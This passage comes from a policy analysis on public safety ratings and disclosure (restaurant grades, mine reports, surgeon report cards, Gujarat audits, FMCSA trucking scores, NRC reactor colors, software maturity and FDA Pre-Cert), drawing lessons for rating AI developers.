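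A safety profile could look worse as a company becomes safer, because employees report more of what goes wrong. Johnson avoided this problem by leaving out inspections that began with a complaint. Similarly, an AI developer's profile could list incidents found through routine checks separately from those found through tips.

More tips would also raise the chance that outsiders discover a hidden incident, though perhaps not by enough to make a developer report it. The careless developer in the earlier example would report its incidents despite the rating only if the chance of discovery exceeded 37.5%. If tips raised that chance by 15% from its original 30%, it would reach only 34.5%, and the developer would still hide its incidents.

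AI developers seldom face strong unions, but their most skilled researchers are hard to replace and can leave for a rival, so these researchers may have some of the bargaining power that mattered in Johnson's study. That power would help most with risks that the staff care about. Factory workers want safer machines because the machines can injure them, whereas an AI developer's failures mostly harm outsiders.

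### Mine safety records in financial reports

Posting records online may achieve little if the people with influence over a company never see them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed researchers to test this in the US by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The same records were already public on a government website, so the law changed only where readers would see them.

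Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after the law. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study covered 151 registered owners. At their mines, safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies improved safety by working more slowly or putting more labor into it.

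Investors seem to have been part of the reason. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, examined share prices when companies disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when a hazard could kill or seriously injure somebody at any moment. The disclosures reduced a company's value by 0.39% on average.

The mines covered by the law were not chosen at random. In April 2010, three months before the law passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner was a listed company, so regulators and the press may have put extra pressure on other listed companies at about the same time. If they did, the study's estimate of the effect of the financial reports would include some of the effect of the disaster.

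The result is still useful for designing AI safety profiles because the intervention was so small. The companies collected no new data and received no score. For AI developers, a comparable step would be to repeat the profile's main entries in the documents that investors, insurers and large customers already read before committing money.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that restores blood flow to the heart. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but imperfectly, because surgeons can see signs of frailty that the official data omit. A surgeon could therefore improve their published rate by turning away patients who looked likely to die.

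Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with national records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program. A fall in deaths after surgery could mean better surgeons or healthier patients, so they followed every patient who had a heart attack, whether or not the patient later had surgery. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not change who was in this group. The team compared the two states with states that had no report cards, and judged how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

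After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals gave severely ill patients fewer bypass operations and more of other, less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. They also found that patients became better matched to hospitals, but that on balance costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

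That qualification matters because the data end only a few years after publication began, and hospitals may have needed longer to improve their surgery than to change which patients they treated. The study also compares two states with the rest of the country, so another change in either state's heart care could have affected the result.

An AI developer could select its customers in the same way. Suppose a developer's agents cause 10 incidents in 100,000 hours of work in offices and another 10 in 10,000 hours in hospitals (these numbers are invented). Its overall rate is 1.8 incidents per 10,000 hours. If it stops serving hospitals, the rate falls to 1.0, although its agents are no safer. If the hospitals then switch to a supplier whose agents cause incidents at twice the rate, total incidents across the two companies' customers rise from 20 to 30.

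The developer could also decline optional tests that its models might fail, or make its agents refuse difficult tasks. Some refusals would be desirable. A company with weak safeguards should not sell agents to hospitals, and hospitals would do better to use the developer that handles such work most safely. The report cards similarly improved the match between patients and hospitals.

Comparing similar cases would reduce the incentive to avoid hard ones. If the developer in the example dropped its hospital customers, its separate rates for offices and hospitals would not change, but its hospital entry would stop. The profile would need to show that gap so that readers could ask about it. Separate rates would not stop a developer from choosing the easiest hospitals, and surgeons similarly knew things about their patients that the risk adjustment did not capture. A better check would be to follow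 everyone who needs a service, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients. A regulator could ask a fixed sample of hospitals every year which AI agents they had sought, who had refused to supply them, and what had gone wrong.

### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

A safety profile that includes audits will be misleading if the auditors write what their clients want. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with its pollution audits. It required plants with a high potential to pollute to send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who risked losing the client by reporting a violation.

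Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomized trial with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the trial made three changes at the start:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
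- Independent technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit.

In the second year, the trial also paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but 59% exceeded it in repeat measurements. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

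The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so this is the strongest evidence in any of these industries that a rule change made firms behave better. But the trial changed several rules at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. A government that adopted central payment without the repeat measurements might see a much smaller effect. The system also ran for only two years, with researchers' help, and auditors and plants might find new ways to collude if it became permanent.

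The audit reports went to the regulator, not the public, and the regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity and water cut off. The trial therefore shows how honest audits can affect plants when a regulator has the power to punish them. Publishing an honest audit would have less effect if no authority could act on it.

It is still unclear who should pay AI auditors, but repeat measurement would be easy to copy for some AI tests. A second team could rerun a random selection of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model. If the results differed by more than chance could explain, the authority could dismiss the auditor or withhold part of the fee. This would work for tests with clear scores, such as one that measures how often an agent deletes files without permission, but less well for judgments about a developer's safety culture, on which two honest auditors might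 disagree.

In both Gujarat's pollution readings and Los Angeles's restaurant scores, suspiciously many results fell just on the passing side of a limit. A regulator can look for this pattern without repeating any measurements, but it needs many results. With only a handful of frontier developers, it could hardly detect the pattern unless it pooled results from many models and tests.

### When publicity worked

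Publicity changed behavior most clearly when people who saw it could penalize the firm. Restaurant customers could eat elsewhere, unionized workers could press their employers, and investors could sell shares in a mining company. Johnson's finding on unions is especially informative because only employers facing strong unions improved, even though the regulator was the same and the press releases were similar.

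The studies also support putting information where people make decisions. Restaurant cards hung at the door, Yelp's alerts appeared while people were choosing a restaurant, and mine records had more effect when they appeared in financial reports as well as on a government website. A government agency's purchasing rules could require officials to read an AI developer's profile before signing a contract with the developer.

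Publishing performance figures did harm when firms could improve them more easily by changing whom they served than by serving people better. This is easier for a surgeon, who can choose patients, than for a workplace, which cannot choose which of its machines an inspector sees. AI developers are closer to surgeons because they decide who may use a model and for what.

The evidence is much stronger for changes in behaviour than for reductions in harm. Restaurants raised their scores, but the effect on illness is unproven. Press releases led to fewer serious accidents and the mining law to fewer injuries, but both results come from natural experiments. Pollution fell at the Gujarat plants in a randomized trial, but the trial did not involve publicity.

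None of these studies includes an AI developer, and their methods would not transfer easily. Suppose an authority chose three of seven developers at random and published profiles of only those three. There are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven, so even if the profiles had no effect, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that all three outperformed the other four. Any less clear-cut result would be weak evidence.

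A better trial would randomize within companies. An authority could randomly choose which of each developer's audits a second team would repeat. It could announce the choice in advance for half the audits, keep it secret for the rest, and compare how accurate the original reports were. Each developer might supply dozens of audits over a few years, and the comparison would not depend on finding two similar companies. The trial could show whether the threat of a repeat check keeps AI auditors honest, but not whether public profiles change how their readers or the developers act.

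## Scores built from inspections of trucking companies and nuclear plants

A public rating can change how companies behave and still be wrong about which of them are dangerous. The FMCSA has calculated its trucking scores since 2010, so it can test their accuracy by comparing them with later crashes. US nuclear regulation is closer to the AI case, because regulators oversee fewer than a hundred reactors and are trying to prevent disasters too rare to provide useful statistics.

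### How inspections become a percentile

The FMCSA uses its Safety Measurement System to decide which companies to warn, inspect or investigate. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) describes the version in force in June 2026. The system sorts each company's record from the past 24 months into seven categories. In the table, higher percentiles are worse, and a percentile at or above the threshold triggers an alert.

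| Category | Example | Points divided by | Minimum for a percentile | Threshold, most freight companies | Threshold, bus companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | Texting at the wheel | Vehicles, adjusted for mileage | 3 inspections with violations | 65 | 50 |
| Crashes | A truck towed from the scene | Vehicles, adjusted for mileage | 2 crashes | 65 | 50 |
| Hours of service | Driving more than 11 hours | Driver inspections | 3 inspections with violations | 65 | 50 |
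| Vehicle maintenance | Faulty brakes | Vehicle inspections | 5 inspections with violations | 80 | 65 |
| Drugs and alcohol | A driver carrying drugs | Driver inspections | 1 inspection with a violation | 80 | 65 |
| Hazardous materials | A leaking container | Inspections of vehicles carrying them | 5 inspections with violations | 80 | 80 |
| Driver fitness | No valid license | Driver inspections | 5 inspections with violations | 80 | 65 |

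Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10. In most categories that rely on inspections, the agency adds 2 if the officer ordered the driver or vehicle off the road. It then multiplies the result by 3 if the violation is less than six months old, by 2 if it is six to twelve months old, and by 1 if it is older. The agency divides the total by the company's number of inspections or vehicles to get the "measure."

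The agency ranks each company on that measure against companies with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes. The ranking leaves out companies with no violations in the category, so a company at the 50th percentile is worse than half of the violators in its group, not half of all companies. An investigator who finds a serious enough violation can also trigger an alert, which lasts 12 months whatever the company's percentile.

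To set the severity weights, analysts grouped similar violations, because many are too rare to study alone, and estimated statistically how strongly each group was related to drivers' crashes. Enforcement experts then used their judgment to adjust the weights for how bad the resulting crashes might be.

Crash weights are much cruder. A crash counts 1 if a vehicle is towed but nobody is hurt, and 2 if anyone is injured or killed. A release of hazardous materials adds 1. A crash that kills five people therefore counts the same as one that sends one person to hospital. A similar scale for AI incidents would hardly distinguish a serious failure from a catastrophe.

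### One company's score, from violations to percentile

Suppose officers inspected a freight company's drivers eight times in two years and found problems with drivers' hours in three of those inspections. The severity weights in this example are the agency's.

| Inspection | What the officer found | Severity | Time weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months ago | No record of the driver's hours, and driver ordered off the road | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 | 21 |
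| 9 months ago | No documents to support the hours claimed | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 18 months ago | Log not certified, and shipping document number missing | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |

The company has 37 points. Inspections have time weights too, including those that found nothing wrong. If three of the company's eight inspections took place in the last six months, two in the six months before that and three earlier, the weights add up to 9 + 4 + 3 = 16. The company's measure is 37/16, or about 2.31.

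The agency then compares this measure with those of other companies that had three to ten driver inspections. If the company's measure is worse than 70% of theirs, the company is at about the 70th percentile and gets an alert.

With so few inspections, the next one can change the measure a lot. A clean inspection tomorrow would lower it to 37/19, or 1.95, while another missing record that took a driver off the road would raise it to 58/19, or 3.05. A company with ten times as many inspections and violations would also start at 2.31, but the same two results would move its measure only to 2.27 or 2.40.

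The agency scores unsafe driving differently because speeding or texting is often the reason an officer stops the truck. It divides by the number of vehicles rather than by inspections, and gives credit for high mileage. For a company with three tractor-trailers that each cover 120,000 miles a year, the mileage credit multiplies the vehicle count by 1.3, to 3.9. A texting violation four months ago is worth 30 points, and dividing 30 by 3.9 gives a measure of 7.7. If the company had not reported its mileage, the measure would be 10.

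The mileage credit gives busy trucking companies a reason to report how far they drive, and a profile of AI developers could offer a similar credit for reporting how many hours their agents run. But such a credit also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. The FMCSA gives no credit above 200,000 miles per vehicle, which limits the gain from an absurd figure, but a company would still benefit from a plausible exaggeration.

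### Evidence that flagged companies crash more

To test the scores, the FMCSA calculated them from old data and then counted each company's crashes over the following 18 months. In the 2014 test, companies with at least one alert had a crash rate 79% higher than companies with none. In six of the seven categories, the flagged companies had a higher crash rate than the national average. The FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) reports a smaller gap of 61%, from a test that the agency updated in 2018. Companies in the "high risk" group, which have several bad scores, had a crash rate 178% above the national average.

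Outside researchers found much the same pattern. The University of Michigan's transportation institute reported in 2011 that five of the seven categories were strongly related to crash risk. In 2012, the trucking industry's research institute found that in four of the five categories then public, companies with alerts had higher crash rates.

These are predictions, since the crashes came after the violations. But they describe groups of companies, while a public profile encourages readers to judge individual companies.

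### Too few violations and too few inspections

In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recalculated the scores for about 315,000 companies from two years of records. It then checked the scores against the companies' crashes over the next 18 months.

Companies broke most of the rules too rarely for violations to be useful in predicting an individual company's crashes. Of 754 rules, 593 were each violated by fewer than 1% of companies. Among the rest, 13 had some association with crashes in at least half of GAO's tests, and only two had a substantial and reliable association in every test. A rule that companies rarely break may still improve safety, because the rule itself may be why the dangerous practice is rare.

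In two categories, companies with alerts had fewer crashes per vehicle than scored companies without them. Companies above the driver fitness threshold had 2.9 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 3.9 for scored companies below it. For drugs and alcohol, the figures were 3.2 and 5.2. A customer who avoided companies with these alerts would, on average, have chosen companies with more crashes. The unsafe driving score worked much better, with 7.1 crashes per 100 vehicles above the threshold and 3.6 below.

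GAO's other main objection was that most companies are too small to score reliably. About two-thirds had fewer than four vehicles. A single violation could raise the violation rate 20 times as much for a company with 5 inspections as for one with 100. Officers in some states also cite certain violations more often than officers in other states, so a score partly reflects where a company drives.

The minimum for an unsafe driving score makes this worse because it counts only inspections with violations. A one-truck company with two such inspections has no score, and a third usually puts it over the alert threshold. Nearly all the one-truck companies with a score were over it. The FMCSA defended the minimum by saying that a tiny company with three such inspections has shown repeated risky behavior despite little time on the road. That may be true, but these companies still go almost directly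 from "insufficient information" to an alert. A minimum based on exposure would avoid this because companies with good records would also get scores.

GAO tried such a minimum, scoring only companies with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category.

| | FMCSA's method | GAO's stricter minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with at least one score | 28.3% | 14.0% |
| Companies labeled high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
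| High-risk companies that later crashed | 39.0% | 67.1% |
| Crashes involving high-risk companies | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles at high-risk companies | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The last row shows that the two groups had almost the same crash rate per vehicle, so GAO's method did not find trucks that were more dangerous, despite the jump from 39% to 67%. The figures imply that the high-risk companies had an average of about 21 vehicles under the FMCSA's method and 46 under GAO's. A company with more trucks is more likely to have at least one crash, even if each truck is no more dangerous. GAO's method would still help an agency that wants each visit to cover as many crashes as possible.

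*FMCSA Counters GAO Critique of Safety Program* (Patton, 2014) reports that the FMCSA made a related point in its reply. Joe DeLorenzo, the agency's head of enforcement, said GAO had wrongly assumed that a company without a crash was not at risk. He added that the stricter minimum would limit effective coverage to 10% of the industry, and that the scores identify groups with higher crash rates and don't predict an individual company's crashes.

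A rough calculation supports him on the first point. The companies in GAO's study averaged about 3.4 crashes per 100 vehicles over the 18 months. At that rate, a company with three trucks has about a 10% chance of a crash. If an alert means a 79% higher rate, the chance rises to about 17%. About five out of six such companies would have no crash, even though their risk was higher.

The same calculation shows why the score is more useful to an inspector than to a customer. An inspector who visits a thousand flagged companies will see many more that later have crashes than one who picks companies at random. But a customer choosing between two small companies learns only that one may have a 17% chance of a crash and the other 10%, assuming the alert is as informative for small companies as for large ones.

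GAO recommended that the FMCSA revise the method to allow for these limits. The FMCSA disagreed and asked GAO to close the recommendation, but GAO left it open and noted that the FMCSA's later work on the method could address the problem. GAO did prevail on a related matter when the FMCSA withdrew its proposal to use the same performance data to decide whether a company was fit to operate. The FMCSA told GAO that it had no plans to use the scores in this way.

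### A hidden trait behind the violations

The 2017 National Academies panel judged the scoring system reasonable but thought too many of its details, including the severity weights, rested on expert opinion that nobody had tested properly. The panel recommended trying item response theory, a method that examiners use to score tests.

An exam does not observe a student's ability directly. It observes right and wrong answers, and item response theory infers the ability that best explains them. The panel wanted to treat a trucking company's safety culture as the hidden ability and each possible violation as a yes-or-no question. In the standard version of the model, the chance that a company with hidden trait *θ* commits violation *j* is

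P = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here a higher *θ* means a less safe company. The number *b* is the value of *θ* at which the violation becomes likely, so common violations have a low *b*. The number *a* shows how sharply the violation separates safe companies from unsafe ones. The model estimates both from the data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe company has *θ* = −1 and an unsafe one has *θ* = 1. A broken lamp has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, so its probability is 27% at the safe company and 50% at the unsafe one. Tampering with the device that records drivers' hours has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so its probability is 1.8% at the safe company and 50% at the unsafe one. A broken lamp is about twice as likely at the unsafe company, while tampering is about 28 times as likely. The model would therefore give tampering far more weight, without an expert having to choose the weights.

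Another advantage the panel saw is that the model can estimate how uncertain each company's rank is, so a page could show a range instead of a single percentile. The model can also account for officers not choosing trucks at random.

The model's main weakness is that it is based on which violations tend to occur together, not on which ones lead to crashes. Companies with messy paperwork might commit many paperwork violations, and the model could rate them as unsafe even if they drive safely. The National Academies panel therefore said that a full validation needs to establish whether the model fits the data, whether frequent violators operate unsafely, and whether unsafe operators have more crashes. The FMCSA had not directly checked the second point, because that would require expensive investigations of how companies work.

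The agency spent several years on the proposal. According to FMCSA's *The National Academy of Sciences Correlation Study*, it planned to evaluate a full-scale model by June 2019. In February 2023, FMCSA announced that it would not adopt the model and gave five reasons:

- The model was heavily biased toward picking out small companies with few inspections.
- It did not adjust unsafe driving for vehicles or mileage, and so picked companies with much lower crash rates in that category.
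- Most companies and members of the public would not understand it.
- A company could not calculate its own result or see which violations had caused it.
- It took four weeks to run, compared with two days for the existing system.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Faster software might shorten the four weeks, and companies cannot calculate their own percentiles under the existing system either, although they can calculate their measures. The most damaging finding is that the new model produced results similar to the old system's when the agency applied its existing peer groups and data minimums. The more sophisticated statistics therefore seem to have added little to the same sparse data.

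Specialists had mixed views of FMCSA's decision to reject the IRT model. In Transport Topics' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA’s Rejection of IRT*, the consultant Sean Garney said the agency had probably made the right decision, because the model was very hard to understand and needed data the agency could not get. Three members of the panel called the agency's own changes a "positive step" but qualified their praise because it had not fully implemented the model.

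Item response theory would have even less data to use in AI. Exam data cover thousands of students who answer the same questions, and the FMCSA oversees hundreds of thousands of companies. Ten developers could not provide enough records to estimate how sharply each kind of failure separates careful companies from careless ones. The method might help if many models were given the same tests, but the results would then describe the models, not the companies that run them.

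### Who may see a score, and how to dispute it

From 2010 to 2015, anyone could look up a trucking company's percentiles in five of the seven categories. The agency's website carried disclaimers, but GAO found that the Defense Department had written the scores into its minimum standards for companies carrying hazardous munitions. Several trade associations sued to have the scores hidden until the agency fixed what they saw as flaws in the method.

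In a 2015 law, Congress hid freight companies' percentiles and alerts from the public. Bus companies' percentiles stayed public, although they come from the same formulas and have many of the same weaknesses. The law protected freight companies from being misjudged by their customers, while bus passengers could still see scores that might help them avoid unsafe companies but might also mislead them.

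Errors in the underlying records matter whether or not the score is public, so companies need a way to correct them. Under the June 2026 methodology, a driver or company can request a correction through DataQs, a federal system. If a court dismissed the ticket for a violation or found the driver not guilty, the agency removes the violation from the score. If the court convicted the driver of a different charge, the violation stays in the score with a severity weight of 1, the lowest. The company must supply certified court documents, and the rule covers only inspections since August 23, 2014.

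This remedy doesn't cover violations that an officer records without writing a ticket. Those violations still count, but the company has no court case to win and can only ask officials to review the record.

Under a separate procedure for crashes, a company can submit evidence that it could not have prevented an eligible crash, for example because another driver hit its parked truck. If the agency agrees, the crash stays on the public page with the label "Reviewed – Not Preventable", but no longer counts toward the score. The agency introduced this procedure in 2020, after years of counting every crash. Its tests had given some support for counting them all, because they suggested that even crashes that were not a company's fault helped to identify riskier companies. But a company could hardly be expected to accept a worse rating for crashes it did not cause.

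The crash rule would suit AI incidents well. If a customer gave an agent the wrong permissions, or an attacker took control of it, the developer would reasonably object to being scored for the damage. Keeping the incident on the page with the outcome of the review would show readers what happened and why it doesn't count. Deleting it would hide evidence that might matter later, for instance if ten customers made the same mistake because the developer's controls were confusing.

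A right to dispute records cannot help when a company sheds them altogether, as some trucking companies do by re-registering under a new identity.

### A simpler system, announced in 2024

The FMCSA decided to simplify its own model rather than adopt the panel's, and its *Approved Changes to the SMS Methodology* describes the main revisions. The agency will combine more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups, so an officer who records one problem under three codes will no longer triple its effect. It will also replace the ten-point severity scale with two values. A violation will count 2 if it took a driver or vehicle off the road, or if it is in the unsafe driving category and could disqualify the driver. All other violations will count 1.

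The agency will also replace its fixed peer groups. At present, a company that goes from 10 driver inspections to 11 moves into a different group, and its percentile can jump even if its safety hasn't changed. The new method uses the exact number of inspections to smooth out these jumps. A company whose violations in a category are all at least 12 months old will no longer get a percentile in that category.

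In its tests, the agency found that the revised method would select 3% more companies, and that their crash rate would be 10% higher than that of the companies it selects now. FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) puts that rate at 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with a national rate of 5.00. The agency tested all the changes together, so the simpler weights may not have caused the improvement, but the system as a whole improved even without hundreds of carefully chosen severity weights. The designers of an AI rating could reasonably start with two levels of severity and add more only if the data justified it.

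The agency also accepted the American Trucking Associations' suggestion to call the seven groups "compliance categories" instead of "safety categories", the name it had proposed. The new name describes the data more accurately, because most of the categories record whether companies obeyed rules. The agency has to keep testing how well compliance reflects safety.

The revision had not taken effect by June 2026, more than a year and a half after the announcement and 12 years after GAO's criticisms. The methodology published that month kept the old categories, the ten-point scale and the fixed peer groups.

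### Fixed limits for nuclear reactors

In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which compares every plant with fixed limits and publishes the results on a page for each plant. The NRC takes this approach because it does not have hundreds of similar plants to rank against one another and cannot wait for accidents to show which plants are dangerous.

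The page combines performance indicators with inspection findings. The company reports the indicators every quarter, such as how often the reactor shut down unexpectedly and how often backup safety equipment failed. NRC inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time, report any problems they find. Each indicator and finding is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

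The indicator colors depend on published thresholds. A plant with up to three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year, is green. More than three makes it white, more than six yellow and more than 25 red. Each plant's color depends only on its own performance, so all plants can be green at once.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates inspection findings by estimating how much each failure increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. This puts problems as different as a broken pump and a missed test on the same scale. A finding is green if the increase is below one in a million, white if it is up to one in 100,000, yellow if it is up to one in 10,000, and red if it is higher.

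Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, and would be 8 in 100,000 if a certain backup pump never worked. An inspector finds that the pump was broken for 36 days, about a tenth of a year. The chance of core damage that year rose by a tenth of 6 in 100,000, or 6 in a million, so the finding is white. If the pump had been broken all year, the finding would have been yellow. The method lets a regulator grade a near miss in which nobody was hurt and the pump was never needed.

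The colors lead to responses that everyone knows in advance. The table simplifies the scheme as the NRC originally designed it.

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Standard inspections |
| One or two whites in different areas of safety | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| One yellow, or two whites in the same area | A broader inspection of related problems |
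| One red, or several yellows | An extensive inspection of the whole plant, and possibly legal orders |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

A plant's managers can therefore see how close they are to a limit and what will happen if they cross it. But a trucking company may get an alert because its rivals improved, and the alert may lead to a letter, an investigation or nothing. The NRC withholds the details of security problems from the public, since a description of a weak fence could help an intruder. Profiles of AI developers would similarly need to leave out the details of weaknesses in safeguards.

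### All green at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes on top of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems to prevent core damage.

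Davis-Besse's public performance indicators were all green before the corrosion was found, and the plant was getting only the standard inspections. The corrosion had started years earlier, before the NRC introduced the color ratings, but nearly two years under the new system had not revealed it.

None of the indicators measured the condition of the reactor's lid. The closest one tracked leaks of cooling water, and the plant's leaks were well within the legal limits. A slow leak can destroy steel while staying within those limits, which the regulator designed for a different danger.

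There were other signs. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and rust and acid deposits had repeatedly clogged filters and air coolers inside the reactor building. In 2004, GAO concluded that NRC inspectors had known of some of these signs but had not recognized their importance. The NRC's view of the plant's owner as a good performer also helped to hide the problem that should have changed that view. GAO found that it had led to fewer inspections and questions.

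The warning that led to the discovery came from other plants. In 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, and the NRC asked vulnerable plants to check theirs. NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC didn't rate the corrosion red, its most serious color, until 2003, so the plant's profile became accurate too late to warn anyone.

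We can't tell from one failure how often a plant rated green is in danger, and the NRC's system might have led to repairs that prevented other accidents. But the case shows that a plant can be rated all green even when an expert regulator hasn't checked everything important. The colors reflected only what the NRC had thought to measure and the problems its inspectors had recognized.

### What would work for about ten AI developers

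Percentiles would be nearly meaningless for AI developers. If an authority spread ten companies evenly from 0 to 100 and set the alert threshold at 65, it would flag four of them every year, even if all ten became much safer or all ten became reckless. The trucking agency can tolerate this because it mainly needs to decide which companies to visit first, but an authority overseeing ten companies can visit them all.

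The National Academies panel saw one advantage in relative scores: they keep pressure on companies to improve. As trucks become safer, every company may eventually meet a fixed standard, which then stops encouraging improvement. The panel suggested using both a company's own measure and its rank. For AI, an authority could get much of the same benefit without ranking companies by tightening its fixed limits on a published schedule.

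Fixed limits need a measurement that means the same thing at every company. An authority might give each developer's agents the same 10,000 tasks and rate the result yellow if they exceed their permissions more than ten times. A developer could then improve its color by its own efforts, and a customer could interpret the color without knowing how the developer's rivals had done. The limit would have to change as agents took on more dangerous work, since a failure rate tolerable in an agent that books meetings may be unacceptable in one that runs a power station's software.

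The NRC's method of grading inspection findings is harder to copy. Engineers can estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of core damage because they know how the plant's systems depend on each other and have decades of data on pump failures. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI developer whose monitoring system was off for a week. An inspector could instead count how many independent safeguards were still working. A failure that left three in place might be rated green, and one that left a single safeguard would be rated red, as at Davis-Besse. This rough scale could mislead if one weakness would defeat all three safeguards, for instance because they rely on the same model to recognize bad behavior.

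The fixed responses would be easier to adopt, because they need no estimate of risk beyond the color. If a yellow rating always led to an inspection within 30 days, a developer could not negotiate to avoid it, and the public could see whether the authority had inspected on time. The authority would also need to inspect some developers with perfect ratings thoroughly. When a serious fault appeared at one developer, it would need to check all the others for the same fault immediately. Oconee's report of cracks led to the discovery of the hole at Davis-Besse only because the NRC looked beyond Oconee.

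## Public records and ratings of software developers

Buyers and regulators have rated software developers since the 1980s, even though software changes much faster than trucks or reactors do. They have disagreed mainly about whether to judge the company or its products.

### Maturity levels for software companies

In the early 1980s, the US Department of Defense often misjudged which contractors could write the software it needed, which led to extra costs, delays and poor performance. O'Connell and Saiedian (2000) explain in *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* that the department helped create the Software Engineering Institute in response. In 1987, the institute introduced a formal evaluation that buyers could use to judge a contractor.

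The institute's Capability Maturity Model sorts software organizations into five levels based on how they work, without rating how well their software works. At level 1, success depends on individual effort. A level 2 organization manages projects well enough to repeat earlier successes, and at level 3 all its projects follow a standard process. Level 4 adds numerical measures of quality, and at level 5 the organization uses those measures to keep improving.

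Critics argued in 1991 that the grading was unfair and too narrow to judge a company by. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied for the institute that the critics had overlooked its instructions to auditors on how to recommend a contractor. But a level from 1 to 5 is easy to advertise, and Route Fifty's *Maintain control* (2002) complained that a company could claim one much more easily than a buyer could verify it, because the institute left the grading to auditors it had certified.

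A public directory of appraisals later made it easier to check the levels companies advertised. It gives the level, the date, the lead appraiser and the part of the company appraised, but companies could choose whether to appear. The part appraised matters because a company with 10,000 programmers could advertise level 5 after an appraisal of a unit with 200.

Two teams of auditors might also give the same company different levels. *SPICE*, an essay on a later international standard for such assessments, notes that researchers had already questioned whether evaluations based on the maturity model were repeatable.

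Some evidence suggests that more mature processes lead to better software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products from one large company and found that those made with more mature processes had fewer defects. The savings from fewer defects outweighed the extra work the processes required. But because all the products came from one company, the study cannot show whether level 3 means the same thing at two companies, which a buyer comparing bids needs to know.

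### An attempt to approve developers instead of products

In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began testing whether it could approve software developers as well as their products. Medical apps may change every few weeks, but the FDA was reviewing them under a legal framework from 1976. Under its Software Precertification program, a company that showed a "culture of quality" would get a shorter review of each product and would then monitor how its software performed in use.

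More than 100 companies applied to join the FDA's software precertification pilot, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The FDA picked nine. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, lists them as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), attributes the number to a paperwork law that requires an agency to get approval from the government's budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more companies.

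FDA staff visited the companies and appraised them on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". They found more than 250 overlapping measures in use and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security.

Some of these measures would make poor public ratings. One is defect density, the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code. A company can lower it by testing less or writing longer code. Another is a "deployment failure rate", which the report defines as the number of failed software releases in 30 days. Because this measure doesn't account for exposure (here, the total number of releases), a company with five failures in 100 releases looks worse than one with two failures in four.

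The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was impractical without a new law. It could test the approach only on products going through the legal route for new kinds of device, so few qualified. Any special conditions it set for a participant's product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. The FDA also could not require participants to provide extra information. They volunteered a lot, but in such different forms that the agency struggled to develop a consistent method.

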